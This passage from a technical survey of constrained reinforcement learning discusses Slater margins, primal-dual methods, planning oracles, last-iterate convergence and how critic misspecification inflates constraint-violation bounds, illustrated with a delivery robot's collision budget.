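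With high probability, the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost in every episode, so every policy the algorithm runs meets the budget. The search takes polynomial time.

The algorithm stops running the safe policy once its uncertainty about that policy's cost is small compared with ζ. The safe policy's pessimistic cost is then well within the budget, and a large enough λ produces a softmax policy whose pessimistic cost is also within the budget. Until then, each run of the safe policy adds data on the states and actions that policy tends to visit, so the elliptical potential argument limits the number of such runs to the order of d³H⁴/ζ² times a logarithm of K.

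The bound on the number of safe runs grows only logarithmically in K, but with 50 features, 100 steps and ζ = 1, d³H⁴/ζ² is about 10¹³. The theorem therefore does not rule out the robot taking the corridor every day it is in service. The main term of the regret bound, √(d⁵H⁸K)/ζ, is also dH²/ζ times that of Ghosh and colleagues. These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithm may need far fewer safe runs on a particular problem.

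The algorithm takes both the safe policy and its margin as inputs. Kitamura and colleagues note that, in a one-step version of the problem, one can estimate an unknown margin with little overhead by running the safe policy. Knowing the policy is therefore the more important of the two assumptions.

### When the margin is unknown

If a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown, the learner can search for one first. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues do this for tabular problems by running two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies to minimise violation, and the other picks the constraint those policies violate most. A stopping rule ends the search after a number of episodes that does not depend on K, and the learner then switches to the mixing method described above.

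The learner can exceed its budget during the search, but the total hard violation stays constant as K grows. Zuo and Stradi give its order as 1/ζ⁴, which is 10,000 for ζ = 0.1, before other constants.

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) avoids a separate search. Its tabular algorithm, Triple-Q, sets λ by keeping a running total of estimated cost in excess of the budget and dividing it by K^0.2. It updates the total once every K^0.6 episodes and aims for a cost slightly below the budget. It doesn't use ζ or cap λ. For large enough K, cumulative violation is at most zero and regret is of order K^0.8/ζ.

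The required K depends on ζ. One condition is K ≥ (16√(SAH⁶)/ζ)⁵, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a problem the size of Ghosh and colleagues' queue, with 20 state-action pairs, ten steps and ζ = 1, that is about 2 × 10²⁴ episodes. The zero-violation result also requires K ≥ e^(1/ζ), which is about 3 × 10⁴³ for ζ = 0.01. The algorithm does not need ζ as an input, but an engineer who does not know ζ cannot tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

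Wei and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks in place of the tables, which their tabular theorem does not cover.

### When no policy has a margin

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues prove that if violation grows more slowly than √K, the regret bound must depend on the margin. An algorithm that allows violation of order √K can work without a margin.

A simple calculation shows why √K is the natural threshold. Suppose a policy exceeds the cost limit by v per episode. Estimating its cost to within v takes about 1/v² episodes, so the learner may run it that many times before ruling it out, for a total violation of about 1/v. The total is also at most vK, because there are only K episodes. The smaller of 1/v and vK is at most √K for every v, and the calculation does not involve ζ.

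Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, turn this idea into an algorithm for tabular problems. The learner keeps the set of policies that could still be within the budget, given the data so far, and chooses only from it. With high probability, the set contains every policy that truly meets the budget, and it shrinks towards those policies as data accumulates. The algorithm has no multiplier, so the proof does not have to bound one. When the costs come from a fixed distribution, regret and hard violation both grow as √K.

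When an adversary can change the costs, constraint violation is still sublinear without a margin, but the reward guarantee is much weaker because it is relative to only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward. Here ρ is a stricter kind of margin that must hold at every state and action the safe policy visits. For ρ = 0.1, the fraction is about 9%.

In primal-dual methods, the margin ζ normally stops λ from growing. When λ is large, the learner moves toward policies near the safest one. Their cost is about ζ below the budget, so each update lowers λ by about ζ times the step size. With ζ = 0.01, λ falls 100 times more slowly than with ζ = 1. With no margin, these updates no longer lower λ, so the methods need another way to limit it.

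*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) studies a setting without states or transitions, in which the learner picks a point from a convex set each round and then sees a convex loss and a convex constraint. The algorithm keeps a running total of constraint violation and, after every round, subtracts an extra amount that adapts to the size of the multiplier. Over T rounds, expected regret is of order √T and expected cumulative violation is of order √T·log T, and neither bound depends on the Slater margin ζ. An earlier violation bound for the same problem was of order √T/ζ.

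The technique now also works with linear function approximation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) proves that regret and cumulative violation grow as √K in linear CMDPs. The proof doesn't assume a margin, the algorithm doesn't need one as input, and the bounds don't depend on one. A second version of the algorithm gives the same rate for hard violation. This answers Yu, Bae and Lee's open question of whether √K is possible with adversarial losses.

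The adaptive subtraction controls λ without the policy mixing that limited Yu, Bae and Lee to a bound of order K^(3/4). But the convex method's multiplier is an exponential function of the running total, so a crude bound on it could grow exponentially with K. The logarithm of the number of representatives needed to cover the value functions would then be of order d²K, which is too large for a useful bound. Yu, Wei and Lee cap the running total at a polynomial in K, which reduces the logarithm to about d²·log K, and prove that the cap does not change the algorithm's behavior.

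Their theorem allows both losses and costs to change adversarially and assumes the learner sees both functions in full after each episode. It compares the learner with the best policy that meets the budget in every episode. They say that minor changes let the algorithm learn from the costs it observes along its path when costs come from a fixed distribution.

| Method | Setting | Assumption about the margin | Violation over K episodes or rounds |
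|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Linear CMDP | A lower bound on ζ is known | Cumulative, √K |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Linear CMDP | Safe policy and its margin are known | None in any episode |
| Zuo and Stradi | Tabular | Safe policy and a bound on its cost are known | None in any episode |
| Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues | Tabular | A margin exists | Hard, constant in K |
| Wei and colleagues | Tabular | A margin exists and K is large enough for it | Cumulative, at most zero |
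| Yu, Bae and Lee | Linear CMDP | A margin exists | Cumulative, K^(3/4) |
| Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues | Tabular | None, for costs from a fixed distribution | Hard, √K |
| Yu, Lee and Lee | Convex, no states | None | Cumulative, √K·log K |
| Yu, Wei and Lee | Linear CMDP | None | Cumulative or hard, √K |

### The margin of a neural network

For a neural network, the relevant margin is the one its own policies can achieve. The derivation of the multiplier bound still works if the learner may choose among mixtures of network policies, because mixing makes the set of achievable rewards and costs convex. But π̄ must then also be such a mixture, and ζ is the largest margin that any of these mixtures achieves.

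Suppose the back corridor is narrow and the best network that takes it averages 1.9 collisions a day instead of 1. The margin falls from 1 to 0.1, and the standard cap of 2H/ζ must be ten times higher. If the best network averages 2.1, no setting of the network's weights meets the budget, even though a better controller could. λ then rises until it reaches its cap, or without limit if there is none.

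Training also has to find the safe policy. A network that has learned to use the lobby may have weights where every small change causes more collisions, so raising λ does not lead it to the corridor. The engineer would again see a cost above the budget and a rising λ, and could not tell from these two curves alone whether no setting of the weights meets the budget or training has failed to find one that does.

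Setting a budget does not guarantee that a margin exists. People usually base the budget on how much harm or expense they will tolerate, and they may set it before anyone has found a policy that meets it.

One way to check is to train a network to minimise cost alone and then measure the cost of the resulting policy. Suppose this policy averages 1.2 collisions over 1,000 new simulated days, and the simulator ends a day early if it reaches ten collisions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the true mean is below about 1.59 with 95% confidence. The margin in that simulator is therefore at least 0.41, and the cap requires only this lower bound. If training fails to find a safe enough policy, one might still exist.

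A separate safe controller avoids the question of what the network can represent. The algorithm can run the controller on some days and the network on others, as in the mixing method of Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues. The probability of using the network depends on a valid upper bound for its cost, which is hard to obtain for a neural critic. If there is at most one collision per step, the number of steps, H, is always a trivial upper bound. For a 100-step day, a budget of 2 collisions and a controller that averages 1, the formula gives a probability of 98/99 for running the controller. The robot could run an untested network on the remaining one day in 99 and still meet its expected budget, however badly the network behaved.

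## Planning oracles and averaged policies

The bounds so far are stated in terms of episodes and don't cover computing time. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm picks each new policy with a short calculation, but many theorems for richer function classes assume a planning oracle that solves an optimisation problem in every round, however long that would take. Engineers also deploy the last policy the algorithm produces, whereas most bounds apply to an average over all the policies it tried.

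### Two kinds of oracle

An optimistic oracle searches a whole confidence set. After 100 days in the building, many critics still fit the robot's data, and the oracle must find the one that predicts the most reward, together with the policy predicted to earn it. A critic with 50 weights at each of 100 steps has 5,000 weights, so even with ten candidate values per weight, a brute-force search would cover 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

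A best-response oracle solves only an unconstrained problem. Given a multiplier λ, it returns a policy that maximises R(π) − λC(π).

If the problem is small and fully known, linear programming can find the best randomised policy under limits on expected cost in polynomial time, as McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with a single constraint. McMahan's polynomial-time algorithm finds a deterministic policy that matches the best reward but may exceed each budget by a small ε.

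### Reducing constrained learning to unconstrained learning

A learner that can plan for any reward can act as a best-response oracle at every λ. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into an algorithm. The learner first explores without any reward, and collects enough data to plan for whatever reward it receives later. It then asks whether some policy earns at least v within the budget, and repeats three steps:

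1. The planner returns a near-optimal policy for the current weights on reward and cost.
2. The learner runs this policy for one episode and records the total reward and cost.
3. It shifts the weights by gradient ascent towards the requirements that the policy missed.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture policy that draws one of the T policies uniformly at random. A binary search over v then finds the highest reward achievable within the budget.

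Suppose the target is 9 deliveries with at most 2 collisions. The closest mixture takes the lobby on 70% of days and averages 8.8 deliveries and 2.4 collisions, missing the two targets by 0.2 and 0.4. The best weights on deliveries and collisions are in the same proportion, so the planner maximises deliveries minus 2 times collisions, which is the Lagrangian at λ⋆ = 2. No mixture reaches the target, so the binary search lowers v to 8.

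The number of rounds is of order H²/ε², where ε is the permitted error. With 100 steps and an error of 1, that is 10,000 calls to the planner for each value of v, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a linear CMDP, exploration takes on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, or about 10¹⁷ with d = 50 features. Miryoosefi and Jin point out that their approach gives no regret guarantee, because exploration ignores the reward. Exploration also ignores the cost, so the guarantee covers collisions under the final mixture but not during exploration.

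### Searching for the multiplier

Some algorithms search for a suitable λ within each episode, which can take a lot of computation. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff published an algorithm in 2024 that bounds hard violation by order √K in linear CMDPs. According to Kitamura and colleagues, it requires computation of order K^H. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps, K^H is 10⁴⁰.

The usual ways to solve the constrained problem don't work here. The size of a linear program grows with the number of states. The Lagrangian method relies on values being linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair, but the algorithm clips its value estimates to a plausible range, and clipped estimates need not be linear in those frequencies.

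Kitamura and colleagues instead use bisection to choose among softmax policies, repeatedly halving the interval of possible λ values. The policies change smoothly but sometimes very fast with λ, because the estimates at each step depend on the softmax choices at all later steps. A change of Δ in λ can alter the estimated cost by up to the order of (KH)^H·Δ. In the same example, (KH)^H is 10⁵⁰, so a grid fine enough to control this change would need about that many points. Bisection reaches the same precision in about 166 halvings.

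Bisection needs one λ with an estimated cost above the budget and another with an estimated cost within it. If the values were exact, raising λ would never increase the softmax policy's cost. With estimated values the cost can rise, so the proof bounds the estimates above and below by true values. It uses these bounds to show that the largest permitted λ gives a policy within budget once the learner is confident enough about its known safe policy. With several constraints, λ is a vector, and Kitamura and colleagues leave open how to search for it efficiently.

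### When planning is hard

Learning can require few samples and still be computationally hard. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with deterministic transitions, a fixed number of actions, and optimal state values and action-values that are linear in known features. They convert a logical formula with at most one satisfying assignment into such a problem, so a fast learner could decide whether the formula has a solution. Complexity theorists believe no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) strengthens the result to an exponential lower bound on computing time, under a stronger assumption about how hard such logic problems are. Like the earlier negative results, both carry over to constrained problems.

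Linear CMDPs avoid this obstacle because the backup of every function is linear. *Linear Bellman completeness* requires this only for backups of linear functions. The exploration bonus √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is not linear in φ, so an estimate that includes it may have a backup outside the class, and the method for linear CMDPs no longer works. Learners need only polynomially many samples in this setting, but researchers have found efficient algorithms only under further assumptions. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, review the known cases and add one:

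- The learner has a simulator that can start from any state and action.
- Some policy reaches every direction in feature space with reasonable probability.
- There are few actions. The algorithm for this case takes time exponential in their number.
- Transitions are deterministic, although rewards and starting states may be random. This is the case that Wu and colleagues solve, even for infinitely many actions.

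Their algorithm explores by adding random noise to the critic's weights, but only in directions of feature space that the data have not covered, because noise in every direction could grow exponentially over the steps of an episode. With deterministic transitions, an episode that stays within the covered directions adds no exploration error. An episode that leaves them adds at least one new direction at some step. Such episodes can occur at most dH times, or 5,000 times with d = 50 features and H = 100 steps. Each round also requires a least-squares fit under convex constraints, which Wu and colleagues show how to approximate with a random walk.

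None of these cases includes a budget. But the definition covers the transitions separately from the reward, so replacing the reward with reward minus λ times a linear cost keeps the problem in the same class. One of these algorithms could then act as the best-response planner at each λ, if the learner also measures the cost of the returned policies. Wu and colleagues report that sample-efficient algorithms exist for the broader function classes theorists have studied, but that no computationally efficient ones are known.

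### Replacing the oracle with gradient steps

PPO-Lagrangian uses gradient steps instead of a planning oracle. It collects a batch of episodes, takes some gradient steps on the network's weights, and updates λ. The training loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient steps may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would score far higher.

The duality argument shows what this costs. Let δₖ be the difference between the highest possible Lagrangian score at λₖ and the score of the policy πₖ that the algorithm actually uses. The best policy within the budget scores at least R(π⋆), so

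R(π⋆) − R(πₖ) + λₖ(C(πₖ) − b) ≤ δₖ.

Now add (Y − λₖ)(C(πₖ) − b) to both sides and sum over the episodes. If the λ updates use exact costs, the earlier bound on the multiplier error gives

Regret + Y·Violation ≤ Σₖ δₖ + ξH√K.

Setting Y = ξ and extracting the violation as before, with ξ ≥ 2λ⋆, gives

Violation/K ≤ 2δ̄/ξ + 2H/√K,

where δ̄ is the average of the δₖ. The second term vanishes with more training, but the first does not. With ξ = 4 and δ̄ = 1, the bound never falls below half a collision a day.

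Raising the cap on λ may not help, because δₖ can grow with λ. If the network is stuck on the lobby route, it scores 10 − λ, while the corridor scores 6 + λ. The error δₖ is then 2λ − 4, which grows as λ approaches the cap.

An engineer usually can't measure the error δₖ, because that requires knowing the best achievable score. Finding a better policy gives a lower bound on the error, but a flat training curve doesn't bound it from above.

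The error also affects the direction in which λ moves. At λ = 2 the lobby and the corridor are both exact best responses, but the lobby would raise λ and the corridor would lower it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, avoid such ties by adding τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, to the Lagrangian. The best response is then unique. For one constraint and a discount factor γ, if a policy scores within δ of the best response, its cost differs from the best response's cost by at most

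√(2δ/τ)/(1 − γ)^(3/2).

With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, δ must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ to guarantee a cost error of at most 1. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why a policy that looks nearly optimal can still move λ in the wrong direction.

### Policies that circle and averages that settle

Even exact gradients need not lead to a good final policy. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the lobby. Its Lagrangian is

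6 + 4p − λ(2p − 1) = 8 − 2(p − 1/2)(λ − 2).

This game is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in p for fixed λ and in λ for fixed p. The policy player changes p to raise the value, and the multiplier player changes λ to lower it. The equilibrium is p = 1/2 and λ = 2.

Suppose each round adds 1/8 of the gradient 4 − 2λ to p, and then adds twice the overspend to λ. If p starts at 0.5 and λ at 1, both return to their starting values after six rounds.

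| Round | Probability of lobby | λ after the round | Expected deliveries | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 2 | 8 | 2.0 |

The average is exactly the optimal solution, but the policy never settles, and an engineer who stops after round 2 gets a robot that has 2.5 collisions a day on average. As long as λ stays between its limits, each round changes it by the step size times the signed constraint violation, so the total violation equals the net change in λ divided by the step size. If λ stays bounded, the average violation therefore shrinks to zero over many rounds, even if the individual policies keep swinging.

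A mixture policy matches the good average performance of the policies it draws from, but Lu and colleagues list two practical drawbacks. First, it requires storing every policy from training, which takes 40 gigabytes for 10,000 networks with a million four-byte weights each. Second, the constraint holds only on average over the random draw. If each robot in a fleet draws one of the six policies above and keeps it, about a third of the robots will exceed the budget permanently.

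For this robot, a single policy with p = 0.5 can replace the mixture. For any mixture, there is a single policy with the same average visits, but the chosen network architecture may not be able to represent it. Averaging the networks' weights generally gives a different policy.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Theorists make the last policy converge by adding terms to the Lagrangian that draw the policy and the multiplier λ towards a single point. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) adds τ times the sum of the policy's entropy and λ²/2. The entropy term discourages the policy from switching abruptly between actions, and the λ² term shrinks λ a little at every update. With small enough steps, the policy and λ spiral in towards that point instead of circling it.

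These terms also move the solution. At the new balance point, the pull on λ cancels the push from the constraint violation, so the policy exceeds its budget by τλ, or about 0.2 collisions a day for the robot with τ = 0.1. A smaller τ reduces this excess but also weakens the pull, so convergence takes longer.

Mondal and Aggarwal's theorem covers general parameterised policies, which are meant to include neural networks. The final policy's loss in reward and its constraint violation are both of order ε + ε_bias^(1/6). The term ε_bias measures how far the policy's possible updates fall short of reproducing each action's advantage (how much better the action is than the policy's average choice) on the states that an optimal policy visits. Because of the sixth root, even an ε_bias of 10⁻⁶ allows an error of order 0.1, and reducing that to 0.01 requires an ε_bias of 10⁻¹². When ε_bias is zero,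 the number of samples needed is of order 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁷ for the best earlier result of this generality.

The algorithm needs a simulator because, to estimate advantages, it returns to the same state once for every available action and runs the policy onwards from there. The theorem also assumes that a strictly safe policy exists and that there is only one constraint.

Lu and colleagues start with *dual descent*, which solves the entropy-regularised problem accurately at each λ before changing λ. For tabular problems, the final policy comes within ε of the optimal reward and of the budget after about 1/ε² policy-gradient evaluations. They then replace the accurate solution with n policy steps, starting from the previous policy. If the first policy is close enough to its target, this takes on the order of 1/ε^(2 + 3/2ⁿ) evaluations, up to logarithms. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants,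 the number of evaluations is 10 million for n = 1 and about 320,000 for n = 2, and it approaches 10,000 as n grows.

One policy step can be enough because λ moves slowly. In the simpler analysis, each step multiplies the distance to the current best response by at most (1 + γ)/2, after adding a term for how far the best response has moved. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.995, so the distance settles at no more than about 200 times the movement per round, and a small step size for λ keeps that movement small. This gives the bound on best-response error that PPO-Lagrangian lacks. The bound depends on a natural policy gradient step that uses exact values and adjusts the action probabilities in each state separately. A gradient step on a network's shared weights changes many states at once and need not shrink the distance.

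After the training loop, the algorithm fixes λ at its final value and runs policy optimisation again. It returns the policy from this second run, not the last policy of the loop. An engineer could copy this step in deep training, but would have no guarantee that the second run finds a near-best response to λ.

Lu and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones by the number of policy-gradient evaluations.

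| Theorem | Policies | Evaluations for error ε | Permitted approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Tabular, finite horizon | 1/ε¹⁰ | None |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate solution at each λ | Tabular | 1/ε² | None |
| Lu and colleagues, one step per λ | Tabular | 1/ε^3.5 | None |
| Lu and colleagues, one step per λ | Softmax with linear scores | 1/ε^3.5 | Order ε⁴ |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | General, with conditions | 1/ε⁴ | Order ε⁶ |

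The two approximation errors in the table are different quantities. For softmax policies with linear scores, Lu and colleagues limit the worst error in the action-values over all states and actions, for every policy that arises during training. With ε = 0.1, the limit is of order 10⁻⁴. A continuous cost critic that is off by 1/2 at the edge of a hazard zone would far exceed it. The method also estimates values at a fixed set of up to d(d + 1)/2 state-action pairs, chosen to cover the feature space. With d = 50 features, the maximum is 1,275 pairs, but a robot without a simulator may be unable to visit them on demand.

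Mondal and Aggarwal's condition on the policy class excludes many networks. According to Lu and colleagues, the proof requires *Fisher non-degeneracy*, which roughly means that every small change to the weights must noticeably change the policy. They cite a proof that softmax policies with linear scores violate this condition. ReLU networks also violate it, because doubling all the weights into a hidden unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The weights can therefore move in a direction that doesn't affect the policy, which the condition forbids.

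Lu and colleagues tested their method on small tabular problems. On a constrained problem with one state and two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the optimal reward without violating the constraint. They leave general function approximation and large control tasks to future work.

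## How misspecification degrades violation bounds

Most of the theorems so far assume that the function class fits the problem exactly. If it fits only to within ω, more data removes the sampling error but not the misspecification error. A learner that violates the constraint because of this error does so in every episode, so the bound on total violation gains a term proportional to the number of episodes K, and the average violation stops falling at a floor that can be much higher than ω.

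### A cost critic that reads slightly low

The earlier one-step problem has a cost budget of 0.5 and ζ = 0.01. Its safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.49, and its risky action has reward 1 and cost 0.51.

Suppose the cost critic reads 0.005 too low for both actions, so it estimates 0.485 and 0.505, and the algorithm updates λ from these estimates. The risky action then appears to be 0.005 over budget and the safe action 0.015 under it. The rises and falls in λ balance only if the learner takes the risky action three times as often as the safe one. The estimated cost is then exactly 0.5, but the true cost is

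0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.505.

The learner exceeds the constraint limit by 0.005 per episode and cannot detect this from its data. The cumulative violation is 50 after 10,000 episodes and 5,000 after a million, while a violation term of exactly √K would be 100 and 1,000. The violation from bias exceeds the √K term after 40,000 episodes.

If the critic instead overestimates the cost by 0.005, the learner takes the risky action a quarter of the time. Its true cost is 0.495, which is safe, but its reward is 0.25 instead of the optimal 0.5.

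Learned cost critics tend to underestimate cost when the policy picks actions with low estimates. Suppose two actions both cost 0.5, and the critic's error for each is independently +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, the average estimated cost of its choice is 0.495, because it picks an underestimated action three times out of four. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this kind of bias in deep networks. A constant bias barely shows in the critic's Bellman error, which is only 1 − γ times as large as the bias.

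### Where the linear term enters the proof

In the standard proof, the critic's bias enters the estimation error through the term Y·Σₖ (C(πₖ) − Ĉₖ). In the two-action problem, the cap on λ is 2/0.01 = 200. Setting Y to this cap makes the term 200 × 0.005 × K = K. The extraction step multiplies this by 2/200, adding 0.01K to the violation bound, which is twice the actual violation.

With many states, the learner also has to keep its estimates optimistic despite the bias. Jin and colleagues also analysed unconstrained problems that are only approximately linear. In their definition, the rewards and the transition probabilities at each step are within ω of linear functions of the features. The exploration bonus normally shrinks as visits accumulate, but the bias does not, so their algorithm increases the bonus multiplier by an amount proportional to ωH·√(dk) in episode k. At each step of the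 episode, the uncertainties √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) sum to about √(dK) over K episodes. Multiplying the two and adding up the H steps gives an extra regret of order

ω·d·H²·K.

Carrying this term through the constrained proof should add two to three times its value to the violation bound, up to constants. With 50 features and 100 steps, ω·d·H² is 500,000ω per episode. An episode's total cost is at most 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ω is below 0.0002.

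In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) obtained a smaller linear term of order √d·H·I·K for linear critics, where I is the inherent Bellman error. For the same problem, this is about 700·I per episode. Their algorithm relies on an optimistic planning oracle. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) also finds a regret term proportional to K and the inherent Bellman error for a learner that never explores deliberately, so exploration bonuses do not cause the linear growth.

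An approximation error that shrinks during learning has a milder effect. Liu and colleagues avoid a linear term because their learned features improve from round to round. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), the learner subtracts a correction for model error from each estimated cost. This correction also tends to zero, provided the learner does not reduce random exploration too quickly. Both analyses assume that the true model is among the candidates. If even the best candidate is off by a fixed amount, the correction has to stay above that amount.

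### Amplification by the dimension

The factor √d reflects a real difficulty in the learning problem. Suppose there are k actions whose feature vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, so that the inner product of any two is at most τ in size. One action has reward δ and the rest have none. A linear critic whose weights are δ times the best action's feature vector predicts δ for that action and at most τδ in size for every other, so its largest error is ω = τδ. An equally good critic exists whichever action is best, so the learner can't tell from the features which one it is and has to try the actions one by one.

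About 8·ln(k)/τ² dimensions are enough to fit k such vectors. With a million actions and τ = 0.1, that is about 11,000 features. A learner that cannot try most of the million actions loses δ = 10ω, even though a linear function fits every reward to within ω. In general, with d features and k actions, the loss is ω·√(d/(8 ln k)).

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of construction. It used a binary tree of decisions with one rewarding leaf among 2^H to show that an approximation error of order √(H/d) can force a learner to run about 2^H episodes. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2020) proved a matching positive result. By testing a few well-chosen actions, a learner can always find one within order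 ω√d of the best. A learner that cannot test every action therefore loses about √d times the misspecification error, up to logarithms.

The same construction works for a cost. If every action costs 0.5 except one, which costs 0.5 − δ, and the budget is 0.5 − δ/2, then the Slater margin is δ/2. Until the learner finds the lower-cost action, it exceeds the budget by δ/2 in every episode. With the numbers above, the margin and the excess are both 5ω. A margin several times larger than the approximation error therefore does not guarantee that an efficient learner stays within its budget.

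### The floor when small violations are allowed

Tian and colleagues work out in full how ω, their limit on the worst error in any policy's action-values, affects a constrained problem. Their algorithm measures returns from a core set of informative state-action pairs. If a run reaches a pair whose features the core set does not cover, the algorithm adds that pair and collects data for it. The set never exceeds d̃ pairs, where d̃ is of order d up to a logarithmic factor. The critic's prediction for any covered pair is a weighted sum of the averages measured on the core set, and the squares of the weights sum to at most 1.

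The error then grows in three places:

- **Extrapolation.** Each measured average can be off by ω from the best linear fit. If the core set has 100 pairs and each has weight 1/10, the errors can add up to 10ω. The linear fit can be off by another ω at the new pair, so the total is (1 + √d̃)ω.
- **The multiplier.** The policy update uses the reward critic and λ times the cost critic. If U is the cap on λ, the combined error is up to (1 + U)(1 + √d̃)ω.
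- **The horizon.** A wrong choice at each step costs a little, and an episode has about 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter.

Under relaxed feasibility, the returned mixture policy has a reward shortfall and a constraint violation that are each at most

5(1 + U)(1 + √d̃)ω/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here U = 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), because λ⋆ can be large when the margin is small. The floor is therefore of order √d·ω/((1 − γ)²ζ). Collecting more data can make ε arbitrarily small, but it does not reduce the first term. Without a constraint, the corresponding term in the paper's analysis is 4(1 + √d̃)ω/(1 − γ).

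If γ = 0.99, d = d̃ = 100 and ζ = 10, then values go up to 100 and U = 20. Ignoring constants, the floor is 10,000ω. With constants, it is 115,500ω, compared with 4,400ω for the unconstrained problem. Setting d̃ equal to d also understates the floor. The paper's formula for d̃, with ε = 1 and critic weights of length at most 1, gives about 9,400, which makes the floor nine times higher.

These are worst-case upper bounds, so they do not show that any particular learner violates its constraint by 10,000ω. A learner could do well even when ω is far too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. For example, a continuous critic at the sharp edge of a hazard zone has an ω of at least 1/2. The bound is then at least 5,000, even ignoring constants, on a scale that ends at 100.

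### How much of the floor is real

The proof supports a lower violation floor than the theorem states. The analysis first bounds the violation by the total error divided by U − λ⋆, which is at least 1/(ζ(1 − γ)). The last step then replaces this division by 1, so that reward and violation share a single expression. If we keep the division, the violation floor becomes at most

15(1 + √d̃)ω/(1 − γ),

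which is of order √d·ω/(1 − γ) and does not depend on the margin. In the example it is about 1,000ω without constants and 11,550ω with them. The reward floor stays where it was. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) makes the same simplification in its proof.

The remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) can occur in practice. Suppose the robot makes 100 moves a day. At each move it can pass close to people, which earns slightly more reward and adds 0.02 expected collisions, or keep its distance, which adds none. Both moves lead to the same place. The cost features do not distinguish the two moves, so the best linear critic gives them the same cost and is wrong by 0.01 for each. The robot could easily stay within a budget of 0.5 collisions by keeping its distance all day.

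Instead, the robot passes close every time and averages 2 collisions a day. The critic's estimate for the whole day is right to within 0.01, so λ climbs to its cap. Raising λ has no effect, because it multiplies cost estimates that are equal for both moves, and the robot still chooses the one with more reward. It exceeds its limit by 1.5 collisions a day, 150 times the critic's largest error. Measuring the day's cost directly, without a critic, would not help, because the estimate used to update λ is already nearly correct.

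If the multiplier λ stays below its cap, the average estimated overspend tends to zero, as in the earlier example of the circling policy, so this kind of failure cannot occur. The larger floor matters only when λ hits the cap. Otherwise, the only misspecification error left is the error of (1 + √d̃)ω in the cost estimate at the start of the episode, or 11ω in the example.

### Errors in the policy class

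The policy class can be misspecified as well as the critic. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) analyses a policy with weights θ, which could be a neural network. Its algorithm uses no trained critic. It estimates a policy's cost by running the policy, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, and adding up the costs. The expected total is exactly the discounted cost, so the λ updates are noisy but unbiased.

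What remains is a limit on how the policy can change. Let A_λ(x, a) be the advantage of action a in state x for the combined signal of reward minus λ times cost. An ideal update would raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to A_λ. A small change to the weights in direction w instead changes it by w·∇log π_θ(a | x). The algorithm aims for the w that fits the advantages best on the states the current policy visits. The constant ε_bias is an upper bound on the mean squared error of this fit on the states and actions of an *optimal* policy:

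E⋆[(A_λ(x, a)/(1 − γ) − w·∇log π_θ(a | x))²] ≤ ε_bias.

The bound must hold for all weights θ and for every λ up to the cap. Averaged over the policies from training, the expected reward shortfall is then at most √ε_bias + ε, and the expected violation at most

(1 − γ)·ζ·√ε_bias + ε.

These square roots are much better than the sixth root in Mondal and Aggarwal's theorem about the last policy.

The floor contains the factor ζ because of the extraction step, not because a smaller margin makes the learner safer. The proof bounds the error in the Lagrangian by √ε_bias, and extraction multiplies that bound by 2/ξ, where the cap ξ is 2/((1 − γ)ζ). A smaller margin raises the cap, which reduces 2/ξ and therefore the floor.

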